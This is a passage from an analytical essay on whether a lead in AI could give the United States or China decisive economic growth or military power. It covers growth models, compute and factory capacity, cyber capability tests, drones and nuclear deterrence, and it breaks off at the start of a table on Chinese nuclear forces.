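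Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, explain this with "weak links", tasks that production cannot do without. If machines did every task but one in unlimited quantities, total output would still be no larger than the last task allowed. They estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had automated no new tasks after 1950. Better machines helped mainly because companies kept finding more tasks for them. (To measure which tasks companies had automated and when, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT, and they call this measurement "heroic".)

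They then projected the process forward. If automation continues as it has in the past, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, growth accelerates until the model's incomes become infinite around 2060. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), growth in the fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040. The blog's author expects at least 30% by then, believing automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

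In a simple case, their formula for combining tasks reduces to Amdahl's law, so output can rise at most fivefold if AI makes 80% of tasks almost free. That allows about six years of growth at 30%, so the leader in the example would pass half of world output but stall at about 59%. Reaching 90% would take 14 years at that rate. Output would rise about 39-fold, which is possible only if the tasks AI can't speed up make up less than 3% of the total. Displaced workers could raise the limit somewhat by moving into those tasks, but a country would still have to automate almost everything to dominate by growth alone.

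In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks such bottlenecks largely explain why economists expect so much less growth than AI researchers do. Past data can't settle this disagreement, because earlier machines could not take over the judgement that remained with people. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives deciding which hypothesis to test as an example of a weak link. That step already looks less likely to remain a bottleneck, because in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests the best model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts did. Manual work may remain a bottleneck for longer.

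### Factories, energy and minerals

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that if AI completely automated thinking, physical capital, such as compute and robots, would replace human thought as the economy's bottleneck. AI's share of income might rise sharply at first and then fall towards zero, with nearly all income eventually going to the owners of physical capital. How high AI's share rose would depend partly on how many existing machines it could operate. A country with the best AI but too few factories might therefore benefit greatly for only a few years.

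Minerals could become a limit too. The Council of Economic Advisers cites an estimate that by 2030 data centres alone could need more than 10% of today's world supply of gallium, a metal used in some chips. China produces nearly all of it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argue that if capital can fully replace labour, natural resources become the scarce input, and in the long run all the gains from higher productivity go to the owners of those resources.

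A leading country might escape these limits by going into space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Davidson suggests that a country far ahead in technology could take most of the rest. That could make a temporary lead permanent, because the resources would be gone by the time other countries caught up. But if each country took a share in proportion to its economy, space would not make any country dominant that wasn't already.

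### Selling AI abroad

The leading country would earn a lot by selling its AI abroad, but the sales would also help the buyers keep up. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. Davidson describes American AI systems telling German workers how to build robots with their existing machines. If several American companies competed for the business, German manufacturers might keep most of the profit. The robots would also be in Germany, where they could build more robots. An American company with no competitors could charge much more. If Washington banned the sales, Chinese developers would be keen to supply the AI instead.

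People abroad already use a lot of American AI. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that only 19% of ChatGPT's traffic came from the United States, and that middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1%, partly because they lack electricity.

Investment might spread the gains less than trade does. In textbook economics, capital flows to poorer countries because it is scarce there and so earns more. AI could reverse that flow by making machines most profitable where they replace expensive workers.

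### Models of a great divergence

Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020), in *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, studied that reversal for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Their model has a rich region and a poor one, with 15 times as much output per person in the rich one, roughly the gap between the United States and low-income countries. "Robots" stand for all technology that replaces labour, and their productivity doubles in both regions. The result depends on how easily robots can replace people, which the model measures with a number σ:

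ratio of robots per worker = (ratio of wages)^σ

If σ is 3 and wages are twice as high in the rich region, companies there use eight times as many robots per worker, so they gain much more when robots improve. Output in the rich region rises by about 39% in the long run, or about 23% if robots replace only unskilled workers. The poor region gains less. Its output falls for a while because its savers invest in the rich region's robots, though the savers later earn income from those investments. If σ is 1, both regions gain equally.

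In this model, the regions diverge even though both have the same technology, so a country doesn't need a lead in AI to benefit more from it. But 39% is small compared with explosive growth, since an economy growing at 30% a year would gain that much in about 15 months. China also doesn't closely resemble the model's poor region. Middle-income countries' share of the world's industrial robots rose from about 5% in 2010 to almost 24% in 2016, largely because of China.

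Korinek and Stiglitz use theory alone and make no numerical forecast. In one of their models, poor countries export goods made with cheap labour, and a new technology lets capital do more of the work. World output rises, but labour's share of it falls. Unless capital is very abundant, the fall in labour's share outweighs the rise in output, and a country that has only labour to sell becomes poorer in absolute terms. They expect China may be among the winners, since its economy no longer depends on cheap labour in the same way.

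Other IMF economists also expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, modeled the world economy, with each country's gains depending on its mix of industries, its readiness for AI, and its access to data and technology. Advanced economies gain the most in the model, and Cerutti and colleagues expect growth differences to persist even if poor countries become better prepared. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, focus on the skills a country needs before it can catch up. They recommend watching whether AI makes new technology cheaper to adopt, which would help countries that are behind, or mainly helps workers and companies that are already capable.

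The White House report takes the phrase "Great Divergence" from the history of the Industrial Revolution, but it doesn't model such a divergence. The Council of Economic Advisers compares countries' investment, models and use of AI, and finds the United States first on most measures and China second. It collects forecasts that AI will raise output by about 1% to 45% over ten years if it replaces only part of human labour. Even a 45% increase over a decade adds less than 4 percentage points a year to growth. Hanson's forecast of 45% growth a year doesn't assume that AI's role is limited in this way, and the Council says such scenarios are generally outside the scope of its report.

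### America's compute and China's factories

None of these models of rich and poor countries fits the United States and China well, which have different strengths. The United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing power in May 2025, according to the Council of Economic Advisers, although the data cover only 10 to 20% of the world's AI clusters. American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion for Chinese companies. The Chinese government makes up some of the difference, with an estimated $56 billion of public spending on AI in 2025.

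China accounts for nearly 30% of world manufacturing and about a third of the world's electricity, roughly twice the American share of each. If compute remains the scarcest input, the United States should gain more from AI. If robots, power plants and factories become scarcer than compute, China could gain more, even if its models were slightly worse. Davidson thinks China could rise above half of world output if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out.

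The United States would therefore have to expand its factories and power supply before China obtained AI good enough to run its own. American companies could build in allied countries, but that would help the American-led bloc more than the United States alone. The US lead in AI is several months, while a large factory or power plant usually takes years to build. China therefore looks likely to get the AI before the US expansion is finished, unless AI makes construction much faster.

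Neither country is growing anywhere near 30% a year. China's official growth rate for 2025 was about 5%. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, Chinese growth is slowing towards the rate of other emerging markets, while growth in America's potential output was speeding up even before AI.

Building data centres raises output before anyone uses them productively. The Council of Economic Advisers calculates that AI investment alone added 1.3 percentage points to annualised American growth in the first half of 2025. It also traces much of the productivity gain of the 1990s to investments made in the 1970s and 1980s. We therefore can't infer much from the current figures about what more capable AI could do. But if the United States grew at 4% a year while the rest of the world grew at 3%, it would need more than a century to reach half of world output.

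## When does an early economic lead grow, and when does it fade?

A country could also pull away without a sudden jump in growth, if each year's lead helped to produce a bigger one the next year. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, uses a mathematical model to examine when this would happen. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, whose AI can do any work a person can. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if better AI, wider use of AI and new investment reinforce one another so strongly that its lead keeps widening, and the follower can't restore the balance soon enough to matter.

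By definition, a decisive economic advantage depends on whether the lead is growing, whatever its size, so a leader that is 30% richer and pulling away has one, while a leader that is three times richer but losing ground does not.

### The three gaps

The technology gap, *x*, measures how much more productive the leader's AI and methods make each unit of work. The deployment gap, *z*, measures how much more work the leader gets out of AI across its economy. The hardware gap, *h*, compares the chips, data centres and energy that run each economy's AI. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so doubling a gap squares the ratio. A gap of 0 means the two economies are level, 0.69 is a twofold lead and 4.6 is a hundredfold lead.

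The first equation describes technology:

yearly change in *x* = φ + β*z* − *f*₁*x*

Here φ is a temporary head start in research. β measures how much the leader's AI improves through use, which produces data and experience. (This is not the β in Ord's model.) The last term represents catch-up, with the gap fading at the rate *f*₁ as the follower copies the leader and makes its own discoveries. If *f*₁ is negative, the gap instead adds to its own growth, because better AI speeds up the search for still better AI.

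The second equation describes deployment:

yearly change in *z* = ξ + ρ*x* − *f*₂*z* − τ(*z* − *h*)

This equation also has a temporary head start, ξ, and a fading rate, *f*₂. The parameter ρ measures how strongly improvements in AI encourage people to use more of it. The τ term applies only when *z* is larger than *h*, meaning the leader lacks the hardware to use as much AI as it wants. The larger τ is, the more the shortage holds back deployment. During a shortage, the leader learns only from the AI it can run, so *h* replaces *z* in the first equation.

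The third equation describes hardware:

yearly change in *h* = ψ + μ*y* − *f*₃*h*

ψ is the head start in hardware, and *f*₃ is the rate at which the gap fades as the follower builds its own chip factories and data centres. *y* is the gap in income per person, and μ measures how readily the leader turns extra income into extra hardware. Once investment has caught up with productivity, *y* equals *x* + *z*, or *x* + *h* when hardware is short.

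### The condition for a growing lead

Suppose the head start is over and hardware is plentiful. If the technology and deployment gaps both grow at the same rate *g*, the first two equations become:

(*g* + *f*₁)*x* = β*z*

(*g* + *f*₂)*z* = ρ*x*

Multiplying them together and cancelling *x* and *z* gives:

(*g* + *f*₁)(*g* + *f*₂) = βρ

When *g* is zero, the left side is *f*₁*f*₂. So if both gaps would fade on their own, the lead grows only if βρ is larger than *f*₁*f*₂. For the lead to grow, the leader has to learn from using AI, and extend its use, faster than the follower catches up.

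Suppose both gaps fade at 0.2 a year. If β and ρ are both 0.1, then *g* is −0.1 and the gap halves in about 7 years. A leader that starts out twice as rich is 1.4 times as rich after 7 years and 1.2 times after 14. If countries learn more from their AI, so that β and ρ are both 0.3, then *g* is +0.1 and the gap doubles in about 7 years. The same leader is then 4 times as rich after 7 years, 16 times after 14 and 100 times after 19.

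This "flywheel" doesn't require self-improving AI, and it doesn't always favour the country with the best technology. Suppose American AI is 50% better, but China gets twice as much work out of AI. With the values from the runaway example, China overtakes the United States in technology after a little over two years and then pulls away, because it learns more by using AI more widely. In an online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma likewise suggests that China's record of large-scale deployment and construction could give it an advantage that doesn't depend on frontier models.

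Companies already learn from deployment. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a developer that logs millions of conversations between users and its chat models, selects useful ones and trains the next version on them. The developer aims to make the models more engaging, so the paper is weak evidence about how much a whole economy would learn from using AI.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds a similar threshold in a model of competing AI companies. Each company's useful data grows as customers use its models and loses value as their questions change. If the feedback from use is weak, several companies share the market, but above a certain strength one company takes the whole market.

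### Reinvesting in hardware

A country that deploys more and more AI eventually runs short of chips and power. This slows the flywheel, but the leader can spend part of its extra income on hardware, run more AI, learn from it and earn still more. With *y* equal to *x* + *h* and the head start over, the hardware equation becomes:

yearly change in *h* = μ*x* − (*f*₃ − μ)*h*

This has the same form as the deployment equation, with μ in place of ρ and *f*₃ − μ in place of *f*₂. The lead therefore grows if:

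βμ > *f*₁(*f*₃ − μ)

With both fading rates at 0.2, β has to be above 0.2 if μ is 0.1, above 0.6 if μ is 0.05, and above 3.8 if μ is 0.01. The last threshold is far above 1, the highest β that Sytsma considers.

A hardware shortage can make a lead shrink when it would otherwise grow. In one of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios, every gap fades at 0.15 a year, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. The gap would double about every 5 years with plentiful hardware, but would take about 32 years to halve if hardware stayed short.

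Sytsma considers values of μ from 0.003 to 0.1, which he matches to annual spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3% to 10% of output. The top figure is about what American state and local governments spend in total. According to Epoch AI, capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If spending is divided the same way, US spending is about 2.3% of US output. At that level, the loop needs a β of about 1.5 if the gaps fade at 0.2 a year, but only 0.8 if they fade at 0.15.

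China's hardware gap isn't shrinking at the moment. Sytsma assumes it would shrink by at least 0.1 a year without feedback, because chip factories and data centres take only a few years to build. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output of computing power could fall from under 4% of Nvidia's to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

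American export controls are part of the reason. In the model, they would reduce *f*₃. If *f*₁ is 0.2 and μ is 0.05, lowering *f*₃ from 0.2 to 0.1 would cut the β needed for the lead to grow from 0.6 to 0.2.

### The simulations

Nobody can measure how much a country would learn from using AI that doesn't exist yet. Sytsma therefore ran the model 4,000 times with random values from wide ranges, such as 0 to 1 for both β and ρ. The leader's head start lasted between 3 and 24 months. Investment followed productivity quickly in half of the runs and slowly in the rest, so in the slow runs only 70% of a productivity gap showed up in income at first.

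He then counted how often the leader became 100 times as rich per person as the follower within 20 years. That extreme gap is nearly seven times the one Alonso and colleagues give between the United States and low-income countries. If the follower grew at 3% a year, the leader would have to average about 30%. Once the gap reached 100 times, a leader with the same population as the follower that spent a tenth of its output on hardware would spend as much in one year as the follower's whole economy produced in ten.

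| Length of head start | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

The lead faded in only about 20% of runs, regardless of how long the head start lasted. In this model, whether a lead grows depends on the strength of the feedbacks. A longer head start only shortens the time a growing lead takes to reach a factor of 100.

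In the remaining runs, more than a quarter of the total, the lead was growing but the leader was on average only 1.3 times as rich after 20 years. These cases meet Sytsma's definition of a decisive economic advantage, but the lead seems too small to be decisive. For comparison, American income per person was already about 2.7 times China's in 2022, according to Forethought.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) included self-reinforcing technology. The hardware loop produced another 80, and the flywheel only two. Runs with self-reinforcing technology also reached that gap faster, in a median of about 10 years, compared with 14.5 for the other two routes. A few leaders reached it in three years.

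Hardware shortages made the flywheel rare. With values drawn evenly from Sytsma's ranges, βρ exceeds *f*₁*f*₂ about 86% of the time, even when the technology gap fades on its own. But growing AI use nearly always caused a hardware shortage before the flywheel could produce a hundredfold gap.

### How the ranges shape the results

These percentages depend on the range of values Sytsma chose to test, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the technology feedback evenly from −0.30, where the gap halves in a little over two years, to +0.50, where it doubles in less than a year and a half. In this model, any positive value makes the lead grow whatever the other values are. Five-eighths of the range is positive, so the choice of range alone made more than 60% of the runs diverge.

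Sytsma says clearly that the model is not a forecast, but he is less careful in his online summary, where he writes that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions". 96% of the hundredfold cases included a self-reinforcing technology gap, which is an exceptional assumption because no earlier technology has behaved that way.

About 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing technology reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Readers can combine these rates with their own odds of self-reinforcing technology. A 20% chance of such technology implies about a 20% chance of a hundredfold gap, and a 5% chance implies about 9%. Both estimates are far below the headline figures of 39% to 62%, though they still depend on the ranges used for the other inputs.

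Sytsma also makes a mistake in calculating the top of the range, which he bases on Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress. After allowing for copying, he calculates that the leader would add about 0.5 to its technology gap each year. He then treats this constant speed as a feedback rate, so the gap grows faster as it gets larger. If the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good as its rival's (a gap of 1), it would take about 7 years to become 100 times as good at a constant speed, but only about 3 with the feedback. For gaps smaller than 1, the mistake makes the lead grow too slowly.

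### Intervening at a fivefold gap

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its supply of chips and other hardware. In "ecosystem containment", the follower discourages other countries from adopting the leader's AI.

When technology was self-reinforcing, strong denial prevented 11.5% of the hundredfold gaps and delayed the rest by an average of 1.3 years. When it wasn't, strong denial prevented 92.8% and delayed the rest by an average of 6.9 years. Strong containment prevented only 0.8% of the gaps in the first case and 19.3% in the second.

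Strong denial prevented only 11.5% of the cases of self-reinforcing technology, largely because Sytsma assumed it would reduce the technology feedback by 0.06. That is enough to stop the gap from reinforcing itself only if the feedback was no larger than 0.06, and about 12% of the positive values in his range are that small. A follower that could reduce the feedback by 0.3 would presumably do much better. The 92.8% figure is also less precise than it looks, because it comes from only about 80 runs.

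Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower began early. In the runs without it, force mattered a great deal. At a fivefold gap, weak denial prevented 30% of hundredfold gaps and strong denial prevented 93%. Strong denial also worked about equally well across a range of early starting points.

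If the United States is the leader, China is the country doing the denying in these tests. American export controls work in the opposite direction, so the tests don't measure how effective those controls are.

### A check against the present lead

The existing American lead allows a rough estimate of β, even though current AI cannot do all human work. Chinese models have stayed only months behind since 2023, so the technology gap has not kept widening. Sytsma assumes that software efficiency doubles every six months. At that pace, a seven-month lead makes software about 2.2 times as efficient, a gap of 0.8 in natural logs. The United States has received about seven times as much new compute as China, a gap of about 2.

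If the technology gap is steady, learning must roughly balance fading, so 2β equals 0.8*f*₁. With *f*₁ at 0.2, β is 0.08. If other advantages, such as better-funded laboratories, explain part of the American lead, β is lower. With both gaps fading at 0.2 a year, a β of 0.08 is too low for the hardware loop at any spending level Sytsma considers. The flywheel could still turn if hardware were plentiful and ρ were above 0.5.

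Investment figures also suggest that outspending a rival brings only a limited lead in model performance. The Next Web (2026) reports that American private investment in AI was 23 times China's, while the two countries' best models were 2.7% apart in performance. Chinese state funding makes up part of the difference in investment.

However, the loops may still be at an early stage. China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If AI learned much more from doing skilled work than it has from chatting with customers, this revenue gap would matter more.

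### Labour, trade and allies

The model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so there is no task that only people can do. An economy with two AI workers for every person, each as productive as a human, gets three times as much work done as it would with people alone. Sytsma allows an AI worker to be up to 16 times as productive as a person, because it can work 168 hours a week instead of 40 and might also be four times as efficient.

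In an appendix, he treats AI as an imperfect substitute for human workers and finds that a decisive economic advantage can still arise. At first an extra AI worker adds less than it would in the main model, but the difference disappears as AI takes over more of the work. This result holds only if AI can replace people fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution above 1). If AI and people each need the other, as in Jones's theory of weak links, the same formula gives the opposite result, and even a large lead in deployment eventually stops widening the lead in income.

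The model also keeps every feedback constant for 20 years. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster when they were further behind, a runaway gap would level off at some very large size. Kokotajlo, however, assumes that copying would not speed up in this way.

Sytsma's model has no third countries, and its two economies don't trade goods or services with each other. A real follower could form a larger economy with its trading partners and buy robots and AI services from countries that the leader doesn't control. But trade also creates weaknesses, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. Leaving out trade could therefore overstate or understate the American advantage.

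Population matters too, because the model compares income per person. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so if Americans were 100 times as rich per person as the Chinese, the American economy would be only about 25 times as large as China's.

### Wealth and coercion

Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader can force others to obey. He thinks whether wealth becomes political or military dominance depends on institutions, deterrence and government choices, none of which he models. He also denies that the advantage must be permanent, although his report's opening page describes falling behind as "essentially permanent". The more cautious claim is easier to defend, because a model that assumes fixed feedbacks cannot show that they would stay fixed.

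The model therefore shows how one country could become far richer than another, but it doesn't show that the richer country would win the competition. A much poorer country can still be dangerous to attack. North Korea is one of the poorest countries in the world, and the United States has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons.

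## How would an AI lead become military power?

To gain military power from a better AI model, a country has to connect the model to its sensors and weapons, test the combined system, build or buy enough of these systems, and train people to fight with them. A rival that completes these steps faster can overcome a short lead. If a country got a new capability seven months before its rival but took five years to field it, a rival that took four years would field it five months sooner.

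### The case for speed

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. It would be as if armies had gone from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, then to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later. Billions of automated scientists would do the research, and robot factories would build billions of drones. He admits that unknown obstacles could slow this down, but he thinks any military without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within years.

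Anthropic made a similar claim about less advanced AI in May 2026. It wrote that when a model reaches a new level in autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms, the government that controls it can field it in "weeks, not years". The company also says the Chinese army is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks.

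An army that already has the drones and needs only new software may be able to field it within weeks. But this speed also shortens the leader's advantage, because the follower can field its own version within weeks of catching up. Anthropic warns that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster.

### Cyber operations

An AI lead would become military power fastest through cyberattacks, because the model does the work itself and needs no factory. On 1 December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes tests in which three OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network. AISI had spent five months building the network, which had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older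 GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). As recently as April, AISI had reported the first model to beat a small, weakly defended network with a planted weakness.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains why a real attack would be harder. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, like that of an intruder who already had a foothold but no login credentials. The network had no cloud systems or real users and was smaller than most companies' networks, so there was less to search but there were also fewer ways in. AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling",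 because it believes the models can probably do more.

Tests on real software and hardware gave more mixed results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any of the most difficult ones.

In an attack on a state, the models' low cost may matter as much as their skill. At $168 a run, 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000. If one in ten worked against real defences, the attacker would be inside 100 networks, though the 900 failures might warn the victim. The attacker would then have to stay hidden, perhaps for months, and cause the intended damage at the right moment. AISI's test doesn't show whether the models could do that on a live network.

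Many critical systems also have no connection to outside networks. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Weisiger (2025) argues that even AGI could not reliably cross such an "air gap". Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, did cross one, damaging centrifuges at an isolated Iranian nuclear site around 2010. But it took years to prepare and was built for one kind of equipment at one site.

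An attack on a whole country's forces would have to work at many sites at once, without a full rehearsal. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point about nuclear first strikes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). If an attacker had to disable 100 systems, with an independent 99% chance of success at each, all 100 attacks would succeed only about 37% of the time. In a conventional war, though, an attacker doesn't need every attack to succeed, because an air force that lost the networks at 90 of its 100 bases would be in serious trouble.

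Defenders can use the same models. Anthropic says Firefox's developers used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that developers of the Linux operating system's core had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). His colleague Dave Chismon still expects AI to help attackers more, because defenders can't yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One likely reason is that defenders have to keep their systems running while they change them.

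So far AI has made cyberattacks more common without making them decisive. Martin (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, but that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. Weisiger points out that no cyberattack has ever disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use its full capabilities. But Russia relied on human hackers for most of that war, so its record is weak evidence about what much better AI could do.

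An American lead in hacking might not last long. GPT-6 Astra was available by September 2026, so if China stays seven months behind, it will have a comparable model around April 2027. The delay could be longer, because the Chinese model Kimi K3 did worse at hacking than at most other tasks.

### Intelligence and planning

Armies can also use AI to sort through intelligence and plan operations. The software may arrive quickly, but it has to run on classified networks and receive data from satellites, drones and intercepted messages, and officers have to learn when to trust it. The first steps can take less than a year. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone video, started in April 2017 and had software in use in the Middle East by the end of that year. But the task was narrow, and people still checked the results.

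Weisiger doubts that better planning would bring easy victories, because opponents learn to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can advance along a northern or a southern road and the defender can block only one. If the defender chooses by coin toss, the attacker's chosen road will be open half the time, however intelligent its planner is. AI could still help the attacker by intercepting the defender's orders or spotting the troops as they move, since a random choice protects the defender less once it can be discovered.

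His main historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940, when Germany deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come. If the Allies had understood the plan sooner, they could have surrounded the attacking army. Weisiger argues that AGI might identify the best gamble available, but it would still be a gamble. He also expects the first military AGI to have blind spots that an enemy could find, since current AI is impressive at solving problems but also makes basic reasoning errors.

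Even so, small advantages can add up. A side with a 55% chance of winning each of 100 equally important engagements would win more than half of them about 82% of the time. Weisiger's argument is more persuasive for wars that depend on a few large decisions than for long campaigns with thousands of small ones.

### Drones and the factories behind them

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's September warning that if Chinese AI projects took the lead, they could "militarily dominate democracies (for example with AI-driven drones)". Business Today (2026) reports that he had already warned in March that a single leader might one day control an army of 10 million autonomous drones. He fears that this would remove the check provided by human soldiers, who can refuse an unlawful order. DroneXL (2026) notes that the United States is developing the same kind of technology.

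Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, replies that a higher benchmark score does not produce drones, because someone still has to design them, obtain the minerals, make the parts, build the factories, train the engineers, organise the units and move everything to the war. American experience supports him. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline.

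Drones also need constant replacement. In Ukraine both sides have responded to them with jamming and netting, and Weisiger expects no weapon to survive for long when two advanced militaries fight. He concludes that the rate of resupply would limit what an army could do with AGI. In a long war, the number of drones an army can keep in use is roughly:

drones in the field = drones built per day × average days each one survives

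A country that builds 5,000 drones a day and loses each after ten days can keep 50,000 in the field. If better AI doubles their survival time, the country can keep 100,000. An enemy with the older AI, whose drones still last ten days, can keep more than that if it builds 15,000 a day, for a total of 150,000.

How much the larger number matters depends on the kind of fighting. In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model for battles in which every weapon can aim at any enemy:

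fighting strength = effectiveness of each weapon × (number of weapons)²

With 1.5 times as many drones, the enemy in the example would win unless its opponent's drones were each at least 2.25 times as effective. Having more drones matters less when the fighting breaks up into separate duels. The model also leaves out everything behind the front, where better AI might help a country find and destroy its enemy's drone factories.

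China's strength is production. Chinese companies make most of the world's small civilian drones, along with many of the motors, batteries and magnets in other countries' drones. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that China is better than the United States at building things, and writes that in about a decade it added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. The robot factories he describes could eventually overcome the American disadvantage, but people would first have to build the robots in existing factories, and China has more of those.

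### Weapons nobody has invented yet

Faster research might matter more than any of this if it produced new kinds of weapons. Anthropic expects AI to speed up research in chips, biotechnology and advanced materials, so that a lead in AI would widen the leader's advantage in other military technologies.

But research is only one part of developing a weapon. The United States chose Lockheed Martin to build the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in 2015. If research and design took a third of those 14 years, and AI had made them 100 times faster, the aircraft would still have taken more than nine years. For Aschenbrenner's century of progress to fit into a decade, testing, construction and training would also have to become at least ten times faster on average.

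The F-35 is an unusually slow example, since it is complicated and the United States developed it without the pressure of a great-power war. The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb in about three years, and Ukrainian companies have changed their drone designs within weeks. AI could replace some physical tests with simulations, though engineers would have to check simulations of a truly new weapon against reality. New software and small drones could therefore appear quickly, while new submarines or missile defences would probably still take years.

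Winning battles might not be enough either, as the United States found in Iraq. Weisiger doubts that AI could write propaganda good enough to turn people against their own core interests. A message might even harden their resistance if they suspected that AGI was behind it.

### What could come quickly

Within weeks or months, the leading country could plausibly launch more capable cyberattacks, analyse intelligence faster and improve the software in the drones it already has. It could not build a much larger drone fleet or a new generation of major weapons that fast unless robots had already transformed its factories. Because the quick gains depend on existing forces, they would help most in a surprise attack or a short war. In a war that lasted for years, industrial production would matter more, which would favour China.

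The quick gains would also be larger against a country without military AI than against China. Weisiger expects much of the benefit of faster decisions to come well before AGI, so an army with slightly older AI would already have it. He also thinks AI would make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to attack. An American lead of several months might therefore help stop a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, but it would be much less useful for conquering or disarming China itself, which also has nuclear weapons.

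## Could superhuman AI disarm a nuclear-armed great power?

China could destroy American cities even if it were losing a conventional war. A surprise nuclear attack might not prevent this, because China has a second-strike capability, meaning it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the United States could use AI to remove that capability, it could threaten China with destruction and have little to fear in return. That would come close to a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

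Until 1945, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon explains that nuclear weapons changed this, so a government whose army is losing can still do unbearable harm. He compares a conflict between non-nuclear powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weak country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a strong one. North Korea deters the United States and South Korea this way, even though its economic output is about a thousandth of theirs combined.

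Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably end this protection. In Situational Awareness, he imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles behind enemy lines, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence's efforts. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote about the question in Foreign Affairs in 2025 and discussed it on the podcast 80,000 Hours. They also expect deterrence to survive, but are less confident that it would if AI improved within weeks or months.

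Well before today's AI, some scholars thought nuclear arsenals were becoming easier to destroy. Attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities is called "counterforce." In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that more accurate weapons had made hardened silos less protective, and that better sensors had made hiding less effective.

### What an attacker would have to destroy

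China had about 620 nuclear warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook.

| Chinese weapon | Launchers | Warheads |
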